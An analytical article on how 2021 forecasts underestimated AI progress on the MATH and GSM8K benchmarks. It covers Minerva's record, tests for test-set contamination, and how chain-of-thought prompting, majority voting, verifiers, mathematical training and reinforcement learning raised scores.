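Google's researchers released the Minerva result on 30 June 2022, the day the first MATH question resolved. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. If they had released it a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost 6 points too high.

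Steinhardt's review of the first year would then have read very differently. He might have reported that the forecasters rightly expected fast progress on MMLU but underestimated how fast it would be, and that they were a little too optimistic about mathematics. His own doubts about their MATH forecasts would have looked justified.

The verdict depends so much on a single day because records don't rise smoothly. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* gives the average gain on MATH between March 2021 and June 2022 as 2.9 points a month, but the record stayed at 6.9% for more than fifteen months and then rose by 43 points in a day. The record on a given date depends both on how good models are and on whether a team with a strong model has tested it on the benchmark and published the result. In 2021 it would have made sense to expect either no new result or a large jump, and 12.7% was perhaps less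 likely than a score well below or well above it.

The forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025 would still have been too low if Minerva's release had moved by a day or even several months, because each was below the record a year before its date. The forecasters predicted 21% for June 2023, but the record in June 2022 was already 50.3%. They predicted 31% for June 2024, but the record in June 2023 was 69.6%. Their 52% for June 2025 was also below the June 2024 record.

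The error can also be measured in time. If the group's medians are joined by straight lines, the record passes 50% in about May 2025. It passed 50% on 30 June 2022, almost three years sooner. "About three years too slow" is a fairer description of the forecast than "38 points too low", because releasing Minerva a day later would have changed the error in time by only one day, while the 38-point figure would have been wrong the day before the release.

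MMLU provides a third check on the forecasts, and this one does not depend on results from the last day before the deadline. Forecasters had predicted a score of 57.1% for June 2022. Gopher, a language model from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022.

### What researchers expected

Steinhardt did not register his own forecast in 2021, but he recorded his reaction to the group's. He had expected MATH to be hard for AI models in the near future, so a median above 50% for 2025 was "a big update" for him. He noted that the forecasts' trend was consistent with 80% by around 2028, which he said still seemed wild. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* dates the 69.6% result to 2023, and the record had passed 80% by the start of 2025.

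Alexander Wei, who later worked on mathematical reasoning at OpenAI, recalled in 2025 that his PhD adviser, Steinhardt, had asked him in 2021 to forecast AI progress in mathematics. Wei said he predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces his account.

When Steinhardt's group released the MATH dataset, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt admitted that he had been somewhat worried about this himself.

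He concluded that the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done even worse than the paid forecasters, because he had expected less progress than the forecasters did and believed that most of his colleagues expected even less. Some of his students thought the gap between him and those colleagues was large.

The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of one professor's written reaction, his impression of his colleagues, a student's forecast recalled four years later and a comment from someone he did not name. Planned Obsolescence looked for similar advance predictions from other researchers and found none. Steinhardt and his students were also an unusual sample, because members of his group had just spent a long time collecting problems they knew models could not solve. That could have made them more pessimistic than people building the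 models.

Researchers inside the large companies may have expected more progress, but they often could not say so. One participant in a later round of the Hypermind contest skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for many months before the public did. If the people with the best information stay out, contests and surveys of published opinions will miss what they believe. This is a guess in the case of MATH, because the 2021 record has no comparable example.

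Two better-known predictions from late 2021 concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high-school students that is much harder than most of MATH. They came from Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put 8% on an AI winning gold by the 2025 contest and 4% on one solving the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put at least 16% on AI reaching gold level by the end of 2025. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, but not the sixth, which was the hardest. Both forecasters had thought gold unlikely. Yudkowsky had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had, but a single event can't show much about who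 was the better forecaster. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal also depended on that year's problems, since the five solved were no harder than ones AI systems could already do and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved.

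## What models went on to score, and whether the gains were real

Language models passed 40% on MATH and 80% on GSM8K in the same month, June 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues released Minerva in three sizes, and the middle one already scored 43.4% on MATH with 62.5 billion parameters, about a third as many as GPT-3. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) got 82.3% on GSM8K with OpenAI's code-davinci-002, probably the first score above 80%.

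Li and colleagues used five prompts to collect 100 solutions to each problem. A much smaller model, trained as a verifier, scored every solution, and the system chose the answer whose solutions had the highest total score. This method got 82.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 83.2%, probably because two digits were swapped. Without the verifier, a majority vote over 100 such solutions still got 80.0%.

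### The record from 2021 to 2025

The 2024 scores for GSM8K come from two papers that each tested many models in a uniform way. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used five worked examples in the prompt, and *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) used eight.

| GSM8K: date | Model | Parameters | Method | Score |
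|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | Fine-tuning; verifier picks from 100 solutions; calculator | 55% |
| First half of 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Few-shot prompt; one written solution | 56.5% |
| First half of 2022 | PaLM | 540 billion | Few-shot prompt; majority vote over 40 solutions | 74.4% |
| June 2022 (passes 80%) | code-davinci-002 | Undisclosed | Few-shot prompts; vote weighted by a verifier | 82.3% |
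| June 2022 | Minerva | 540 billion | Few-shot prompt; majority vote over 40 solutions | 78.5% |
| Mid-2024 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Few-shot prompt; one written solution | 91.1% |
| October 2024 | GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Few-shot prompt; one written solution | 95.2% |

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the record had probably passed 90% well before Zhang and colleagues ran their tests.

| MATH: date | Model | Parameters | Method | Score |
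|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Extra mathematical training, fine-tuning; final answer only | 6.9% |
| June 2022 (passes 40%) | Minerva | 62.5 billion | Extra mathematical training; majority vote over 256 solutions | 43.4% |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 540 billion | Extra mathematical training; majority vote over 64 solutions | 50.3% |
| By June 2023 | GPT-4 | Undisclosed | Fine-tuning; majority vote | 69.6% |
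| August 2023 | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | Undisclosed | Writes and runs programs | 84.3% |
| 1 January 2025 | Record on Barnett's question | Not given | Not given | 94.8% |

### How large the models were

The MATH extrapolation had put 40% at 10^35 parameters, 1.6 × 10^24 times the size of the Minerva model that first reached that score. The comparison for GSM8K is less exact because OpenAI never told Li and colleagues how large code-davinci-002 was. If it was the size of GPT-3, the estimate of 10^16 parameters for 80% was about 57,000 times too high. Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, scored 1.5 points below 80% in the same month, so that score was at least within reach of models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

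Much smaller models later passed 80%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 91.4% on GSM8K with about 1/140,000 of the estimated 10^16 parameters. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, about 46 times fewer than GPT-3 and 2.6 million times fewer than the estimate. One version scored 78.8% with Microsoft's standard prompt and 80.7% with an alternative one, and Mirzadeh and colleagues measured 83.7% for another version.

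The clearest example of a small model doing well on MATH is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has about 7 billion parameters, and 10^35 is about 1.4 × 10^25 times as many. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 279 problems from the hardest of MATH's five levels, and it solved 58.8%. Its score on the full benchmark must be higher, since most of MATH is easier. However, there is strong evidence that models in this family saw MATH test problems during training, so the 58.8% probably overstates its ability.

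### Scores from running code

A model can also write a program, run it and report the output. For example, one MATH problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Someone working by hand has to notice that n must divide 24, which leaves 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7. A program can find the answer by trying every n up to 24.

Before Minerva appeared, Iddo Drori and colleagues had used Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, to write programs that solved math problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues point out that these programs often called software libraries to solve equations or take limits. They found the results hard to compare with Minerva's, partly because Drori's team tested only 90 selected MATH problems. GPT-4 scored 84.3% with code, nearly 15 points above the best eligible score without it.

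People disagreed about whether the forecasting questions should count such scores, but there is a fairly good case for excluding them. The contests behind MATH ban calculators, and Huang and colleagues barred code from their own tests because they found brute-force search made many of the problems trivial.

The dispute matters for only about a year of the record. By early 2025, OpenAI's o1-mini had solved 94.3% of the 279 hardest-level problems without any tools, so models no longer needed programs to beat the 2023 score.

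### Why developers stopped reporting the scores

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., February 2025) reported that leading models had levelled off at about 95% on GSM8K, that some developers had dropped it from their announcements, and that scores on MATH had passed 90%. At such high scores, a benchmark can hardly distinguish one model from another. The released GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so a score of 95% has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the best models differed by about that much.

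Errors in the benchmark also make scores near the top harder to interpret. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K problems to several leading models and inspected every problem that at least one model got wrong. They found 26 badly written problems and one with a wrong official answer, or 9% in total, although their text puts the figure at 5%. In one of the flawed problems, a farmer has ten stalls and then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". The true rate could be higher, because the method misses any flawed problem on which all the models gave the official answer. The 9% rate is far above the 1.7% disagreement that Cobbe and colleagues found in their final check, probably because two people can read an ambiguous problem the same way.

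If 9% of the problems are flawed, a model that solves all the sound ones scores 91%, plus whatever it gets on the rest. A score of 95% means that the model gave the official answer to at least four in nine of the flawed problems. It may have guessed what the writer meant or seen the answer before, so the last few points are weak evidence of arithmetic ability. Label errors can't explain the rise since 2021, though, because they mostly pull scores down. The team also found that leading models still made some real mistakes on the corrected problems, which the flawed ones had hidden.

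Evaluators moved to harder material. *MATH Level 5*, from the research group Epoch AI, uses only the 1,324 test problems rated hardest. By 2026 the group had largely moved beyond MATH. Its *AI in math* features FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, and in September 2026 it added a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August. In a May 2026 newsletter titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks", the group argued that it is no longer possible to create a short, text-only, easily graded test on which human experts still outperform AI. GSM8K and MATH had all of those properties in 2021.

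### Did Minerva remember the answers?

Both benchmarks and their answers are public, and developers train models on huge collections of web pages. A model might therefore score well because of contamination, meaning that its training data contained the test problems or close copies of them. Minerva is the most important model to check when judging the 2021 forecasts, because its score is the one the forecasters failed to predict.

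Lewkowycz and colleagues made three checks, all with the 62.5-billion-parameter version. First, they searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for text similar to the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's votes agreed most. They read the 250 closest matches, many of them from homework-help sites, and found none of the 100 problems. Second, they changed either the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved. Accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower on the new versions, with no clear advantage for the originals. Third, they removed solutions that closely resembled the official ones and repeated the majority vote, which barely changed the score. The model had produced correct solutions nearly identical to the official text for only 160 of the 5,000 test problems, and those solutions tended to be short.

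Twenty altered problems is a small sample, and the developers were checking their own model. But the gap between Minerva's 50.3% and the predicted 12.7% is so large that even a small sample can test whether memorization explains it. Three quarters of Minerva's correct answers would have to come from memorization, and that much should have shown up even in 20 problems.

The score should also be discounted slightly because the model reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. The team read its solutions to 100 problems and estimated that this happened for 8% of its correct answers, rising to 30% at the hardest level. Taking 8% off the two Minerva scores gives about 40% and 46%, which puts the smaller model right at the threshold instead of past it. Nobody can apply the same correction to the 2021 score of 6.9%, because that model showed no reasoning.

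### New problems and new numbers

Later models trained on newer web pages, and their developers rarely publish their training data, so the best check is to write new problems. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the answers differed. The team also matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems.

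The worst model scored 8 points lower on the new GSM1k problems than on GSM8K, and several families of small models, including Phi and Mistral, scored lower at almost every size. The leading models scored about the same on both sets. GPT-4o went from 93.1% to 92.9%, and GPT-4 did about a point better on the new problems. Human results suggest that GSM1k may be slightly easier, which could hide a small effect of contamination but not a ten-point one.

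Leaked problems probably explain only part of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to lose more, but the correlation was a modest 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers also collected training data that resembled GSM8K, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. The examples in the prompt also mattered. With a different set, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2.

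Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates, with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. A model that reasons out the answer should do about equally well on every version. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which the team took as a hint of contamination. They also concluded more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

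The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the abstract suggests. Each model's original score comes from only 100 problems, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and many of the drops were not much larger than that. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable. GPT-4o's score fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. In a smaller experiment, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and found similarly small effects for some models. Logical errors became only about 1 point more common for GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, but 6 points more common for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

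That last figure helps in judging *DCR* (2025), which lowers the same Qwen model's score much more. *DCR* estimates a contamination level for each model and cuts its score by that proportion. Qwen 2.5's level is 36.1%, so its GSM8K score falls from 59.5% to 38.0%. The lower score is an adjustment, not a measurement. It treats over a third of the model's correct answers as undeserved, and if that were right, changing the numbers in the problems should have lowered its score by far more than a point.

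Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The right total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini fell from 85% on the original problems to 18%, and o1-preview, the best of the models, fell from 96% to 77.4%. This is a real weakness, but it is not evidence of contamination, since a model that never trained on the test problems could still make this mistake if every number mattered in the problems it learned from. Some of the remarks were also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more a customer's loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items.

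### Harder changes to MATH problems

Huang and colleagues applied both kinds of change to MATH by having twelve PhD students rewrite 279 of its hardest problems. The simple version of each problem often has new numbers but can still be solved by the original method. The hard version looks almost the same but needs a different, harder method. For example, one original problem has ten people around a table and asks for the probability that three randomly chosen speakers sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a fixed order and the second must sit next to both the first and the third, so the answer is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1/12 to the hard version in the printed example, and got it right in half of 20 further attempts.

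On the simple versions, most models lost a few points, and o1-mini lost none. The losses came mainly from problems in MATH's training set, which developers are allowed to train on. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model solved 45.1% of the original training problems and 35.4% of their simple versions, but on test-set problems its score rose from 24.4% to 26.1%. This is the pattern to expect if a model was trained on the training problems but not the test problems. Huang and colleagues contrast their results with those of Srivastava and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that models up to GPT-4 lost between 58% and 80% of their MATH accuracy when the numbers changed. Those results would cast serious doubt on the 2023 scores, but the newer models had no similar drop.

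All the models did worse on the hard versions, as expected with harder problems. It is unclear how much of the loss came from memorization, by which the team means applying a familiar method without checking that it still fits. They read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorization. If that share is typical, memorization accounts for 8 or 9 of the 21.5 points that o1-mini missed on the hard versions, though a sample of 20 leaves a wide margin of error.

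### The contaminated Qwen models

The clearest case of contamination is in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems that many researchers use instead of the full test. When given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were 3.8% and 2.4%. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, given just the opening words of the problem about 2^24, completed the question and correctly answered 7.

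On a benchmark released after the Qwen models, the same model completed none of the problems and correctly answered 2%, about the same as Llama. Wu and colleagues also explained why other labs had found that training Qwen models with random rewards raised their MATH-500 scores. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards brought no reliable gain. Some of the reported progress on MATH-500 with these models was therefore probably better recall of the test.

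Even so, a model that has seen the answers may also be able to solve the problems. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the closely related Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 58.8% of a set of problems from roughly the hardest fifth of MATH. It solved 51.6% of new, simple variants of those problems, whose answers all differed from the original ones. That is still well above 40%.

### How much of the rise is left

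The next table compares scores on original and changed problems. It also gives the share of the rise since 2021 that remains if the whole drop in score from original to changed problems counts as false progress. The rise is measured from 34% on GSM8K, roughly what fine-tuned GPT-3 scored with one solution per problem, and from 4% on the hardest MATH problems, the score of the largest GPT-2.

| Test | Model | Original problems | Changed problems | Share of the rise left |
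|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k, new problems | GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | Over 99% |
| GSM1k, new problems | Math-Shepherd-Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 82.6% | 75.4% | 85% |
| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | Over 99% |
| GSM-Symbolic, new names and numbers | Mathstral, 7 billion parameters | 80.0% | 74.0% | 87% |
| GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant remark added | o1-preview | 96.0% | 77.4% | 70% |
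| GSM-Symbolic, irrelevant remark added | GPT-4o | 95.0% | 63.1% | 48% |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | All |
| MATH-Perturb, simple | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 87% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard | o1-mini | 94.3% | 78.5% | 83% |
| MATH-Perturb, hard | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 27.2% | 42% |

The rows for irrelevant remarks and hard versions understate the gains, because they compare a newer model's score on harder problems with GPT-3's or GPT-2's score on the ordinary ones. The older models would presumably have done worse on the harder problems too. The rows with new problems or new numbers test for contamination more fairly. In those rows, the leading models keep nearly all of their gains and the small models keep about 85%.

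The record scores on both benchmarks therefore reflect a real improvement in solving these kinds of problems. The exact model sizes in the comparison with 10^16 parameters are less certain, because the studies found most of the score inflation in small models. But Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, scored 80.0% on GSM1k with the alternative prompt, reaching the GSM8K threshold on problems it cannot have seen.

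## Experiments that show which changes raised the scores

In 2021 and 2022, several teams kept a model fixed, changed one thing about how they got answers from it, and measured its accuracy again. These experiments help show what raised the scores. A list of record scores can't show this, because each new record usually came from a different model with different training and a different test procedure. Four of the comparisons used GSM8K.

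| What changed | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier picks from 100 solutions, instead of one attempt | Fine-tuned GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 33–35% | 55% |
| The eight examples in the prompt include working | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| The prompt adds "Let's think step by step" | text-davinci-002, a later model in the GPT-3 family | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| A majority vote over 40 solutions, instead of one attempt | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 56.5% | 74.4% |

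PaLM is the general-purpose language model that Google later trained further to make Minerva. PaLM's score with written working is 56.9% in one comparison and 56.5% in another because the figures come from separate reports by two teams.

### Writing out the steps

Wei and colleagues gave PaLM a prompt containing eight example problems they had written. In one version each example gave only its answer, and in the other it also had a few sentences of working. The model and the problems stayed the same, so the 39-point gain came from the working. With it, PaLM scored slightly above the 55% that GPT-3 had reached with fine-tuning, a verifier and thousands of training problems.

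Including working in the examples mattered much more than how they were worded. LaMDA, another Google model with 137 billion parameters, scored 6.5% when the examples gave only answers. When they included working, it scored between 11.1% and 17.6%, depending on who wrote them and in what style.

Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with no examples. They added their one sentence after the problem, let text-davinci-002 write its reasoning, then fed that reasoning back to the model and asked for the final number. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight example problems with answers but no working raised it only to 15.6%.

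These gains still depended on how developers had trained the model. Wang and colleagues gave two successive versions of OpenAI's Codex the same prompt, which showed working. The first scored 14.6% and the second 60.1%, a difference that must have come from OpenAI's changes to the model. Text-davinci-002 was also newer than the GPT-3 of 2020, so its 40.7% doesn't prove that the original GPT-3 could have done as well with the right sentence.

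Wei and colleagues tested why writing out working helps by varying what LaMDA wrote. It scored 14.3% when it wrote full working in words before its answer. Writing a row of dots instead gave it more computation, because a model does a limited amount for each token, but it scored only 6.4%, about the same as with no working. It scored 6.1% when it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards, which suggests that the worked examples do more than prompt the model to use relevant knowledge. When it wrote only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%. The benefit therefore seems to come from solving the problem in stages and using the earlier stages to get the later ones.

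### Why smaller models didn't benefit

In the same experiments, written working lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

| Model | Parameters | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
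| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Wei and colleagues found that the small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Some repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the grading program could read. The small models were also worse at arithmetic and failed at tasks that only required repeating the steps of an example with new names or letters.

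Because mistakes accumulate over several steps, a model also has to be fairly reliable at single steps before writing them out is worth much.

To see what a larger model did better, the team read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to leaving out a step and 7 to other causes. The 540-billion-parameter model fixed many errors of each kind. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The larger one first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got the correct answer, 8.

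The threshold of 10 billion parameters applied to prompting the general-purpose models of the time. Smaller models can also reason in words. Cobbe and colleagues had already fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on worked solutions and found that writing out the steps helped it a lot, and Phi-3-mini later passed 80% with 3.8 billion.

### Why majority voting works

Wang and colleagues kept PaLM and the worked examples fixed and sampled 40 solutions to each problem. Taking the most common answer added 17.9 points. They repeated the procedure ten times, and the scores hardly varied, so luck in the sampling can't explain the gain.

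Voting works best when the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts, and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong answers. In 40 attempts, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong answer about 3, so the vote is almost always right.

Voting can also make the model less accurate on some problems. If a problem's wording leads the model to the same wrong answer in 40% of its attempts, that answer gets about 16 of 40 votes and usually beats the right one. The overall score still rises because arithmetic slips and muddled reasoning tend to produce scattered wrong answers, so voting helps on more problems than it hurts.

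The number of solutions that agree on an answer is a much better indicator of whether it is right than the probability the model assigns to each solution. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by those probabilities, adjusted for length, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with an ordinary vote. The model had given right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities. When Lewkowycz and colleagues picked the most probable of many solutions by the 62.5-billion-parameter Minerva, its score on MATH rose only from 21.8% to 23.8%, while voting raised it to 42.0%.

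Extra votes soon stop helping, because a larger sample only gives a better estimate of which answer the model produces most often. Lewkowycz and colleagues reached 97% of the achievable accuracy with 16 solutions per problem on GSM8K and 64 on MATH. Voting also does little for a weak model whose most common answer is usually wrong. It raised UL2's score on GSM8K only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Writing out the working and taking a majority vote can together account for most of the progress on GSM8K in early 2022. Kojima and colleagues reported that PaLM scored 12.5% when asked only for the answer, 43.0% with their added sentence, and 70.1% when they also took a majority vote. They did not retrain the model between these tests or include solved problems in the prompts.

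### What verifiers added

A verifier can choose the right answer even when it isn't the most common one. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that made one attempt. They therefore estimated that a verifier helps about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

This comparison accounts for the models' parameter counts, but not the computation needed to produce an answer. Writing 100 solutions with the smaller model takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one with the larger model, not counting the verifier's computation. The comparison is also imperfectly controlled, because the team fine-tuned the model that writes solutions for the verifier with 2 passes through the training problems instead of 20. Longer training made its solutions too similar to one another.

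Verifiers also need enough training data. With only a small part of the GSM8K training set, they did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, probably because they memorized the correct answers before learning what a sound solution looks like. With the full set, the 6-billion-parameter system's accuracy rose as it generated more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell. The team thought a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scored too highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among the three to five highest-scoring solutions out of 100 worked better than taking the top one.

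### What mathematical training added on MATH

Lewkowycz and colleagues also compared PaLM with Minerva at three sizes to measure how training affected scores on MATH. The single-answer scores below are for written solutions, and the last column shows scores with a majority vote.

| Parameters | PaLM, one solution | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
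| 62.5 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the largest model, the extra training added 24.8 points and voting added another 16.7. The extra training therefore accounts for about 60% of the rise from 8.8% to 50.3%.

The mathematical web pages and scientific papers in the training data came to 38.5 billion tokens. The team kept formulas intact when cleaning the pages, so the model could learn from the notation as well as the surrounding words. The largest Minerva model trained on 26 billion tokens. That is about 3% of the 780 billion in PaLM's original training data, but it nearly quadrupled the model's score.

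Part of this gain could have come from learning what a MATH solution should look like, rather than from learning more mathematics. The team's fine-tuning experiments suggest that this was a minor part. Fine-tuning the smallest PaLM on MATH's own training problems raised its score from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, far below the 14.1% of the Minerva model of the same size. Fine-tuning that Minerva model on the same problems slightly lowered its score. It had apparently already learned from the mathematical text whatever it could learn from the MATH problems.

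The same training helped the largest model very little on GSM8K. Its single-answer score rose from 56.5% to 58.8%, and its score with voting rose from 74.4% to 78.5%. PaLM had scored 17.9% with answers only, so elicitation accounted for about 56 of the 61 points gained on GSM8K, and mathematical training for about 4. The training probably helped so little because GSM8K needs little beyond everyday language and arithmetic, which PaLM had already learned. Many MATH problems need theorems and notation that are rare in ordinary text.

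This contrast is less sharp in the smaller models. The same training raised the 62.5-billion-parameter model's single-answer score on GSM8K from 33.0% to 52.4%. The largest Minerva trained on less than a quarter as many mathematical tokens, so it might have gained more on GSM8K with longer training.

Overlooking elicitation therefore only partly explains why the 2021 forecasters were wrong. Elicitation explains most of the progress on GSM8K, but the forecasts were about MATH. Lewkowycz and colleagues don't give a MATH score for PaLM with voting. Voting multiplied the accuracy of models with similarly low scores by about 1.6 to 1.8, which would put PaLM at roughly 14% to 16%. That is a rough guess, but it is much closer to the forecast of 12.7% than to the actual 50.3%.

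Even without Minerva, better elicitation could have raised scores above the forecast. The same team tested OpenAI's davinci-002 on MATH with a prompt containing four worked examples, and it scored 19.1% with one attempt per problem. OpenAI may have trained the model on a lot of mathematics, so this result doesn't separate the effect of elicitation from that of mathematical training.

### A steeper line

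The training also changed how much a model gained from being larger. Between 8.63 billion and 540 billion parameters, Minerva's single-answer score on MATH rose by an average of 10.9 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 1.3 for the GPT-2 models behind the 2021 extrapolation. Minerva's gains shrank as it grew. Going from 8.63 billion to 62.5 billion parameters added 13.5 points (15.7 per tenfold increase), and going from there to 540 billion added 6.0 (6.4 per tenfold increase).

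PaLM's slope on the same problems is 4.1, already steeper than GPT-2's. The models, their sizes and the test procedure all differed, so the reasons are hard to separate. But PaLM and Minerva differ only in the mathematical training, which raised the slope from 4.1 to 10.9. The training also raised the scores themselves. Even the smallest Minerva scored 12.6 points more than the PaLM model it came from.

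The result of the 2021 calculation depends heavily on the slope. Starting from the largest PaLM's score of 8.8%, with a slope of 4.1, a model would need more than 10^19 parameters to reach 40%, which is still impractical. Starting from Minerva's 33.6%, with a slope of 10.9, it would need about 2 trillion. Using only the flatter slope between Minerva's two largest models raises that to about 5 trillion, but this slope probably understates the benefit of size because the largest model had much less mathematical training than the others. Voting took Minerva past 40% without a larger model.

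Changing only the prompt changed how quickly PaLM's GSM8K score rose with model size. The score rose about 7 points per tenfold increase in size when PaLM gave only answers, and about 29 points when it wrote out its working. If these trends continued, PaLM would reach 80% at about 10^20 parameters with answers only and at about 3 trillion with working. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Extrapolating from ordinary prompting can also give the wrong rate of improvement.

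### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The 62.5-billion-parameter version of Minerva scored 27.6% on MATH when it gave a single answer to each problem. When Lewkowycz and colleagues had it attempt each problem 256 times, it reached the right final answer at least once on 84.5% of them. Some of those answers came from faulty reasoning, but the team estimated that the model had found a valid solution to more than 68% of the problems. Training could therefore raise such a model's score a great deal just by making its valid solutions more frequent.

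In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Developers used this method to build reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model new skills or mainly brings out what it could already do.

The usual test gives a model many attempts at each problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compares pass@k, the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem the model solves in 1% of attempts adds almost nothing to its single-answer score, but at k = 256 the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once.

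Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better on every mathematics benchmark with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On a set of university-level problems from the Minerva paper, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

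During one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning and found that as they repeated the same training problems, the model's single-attempt accuracy kept improving, but the share of problems it solved within 100 attempts soon began to fall. In both cases the model became more consistent and tried fewer different approaches.

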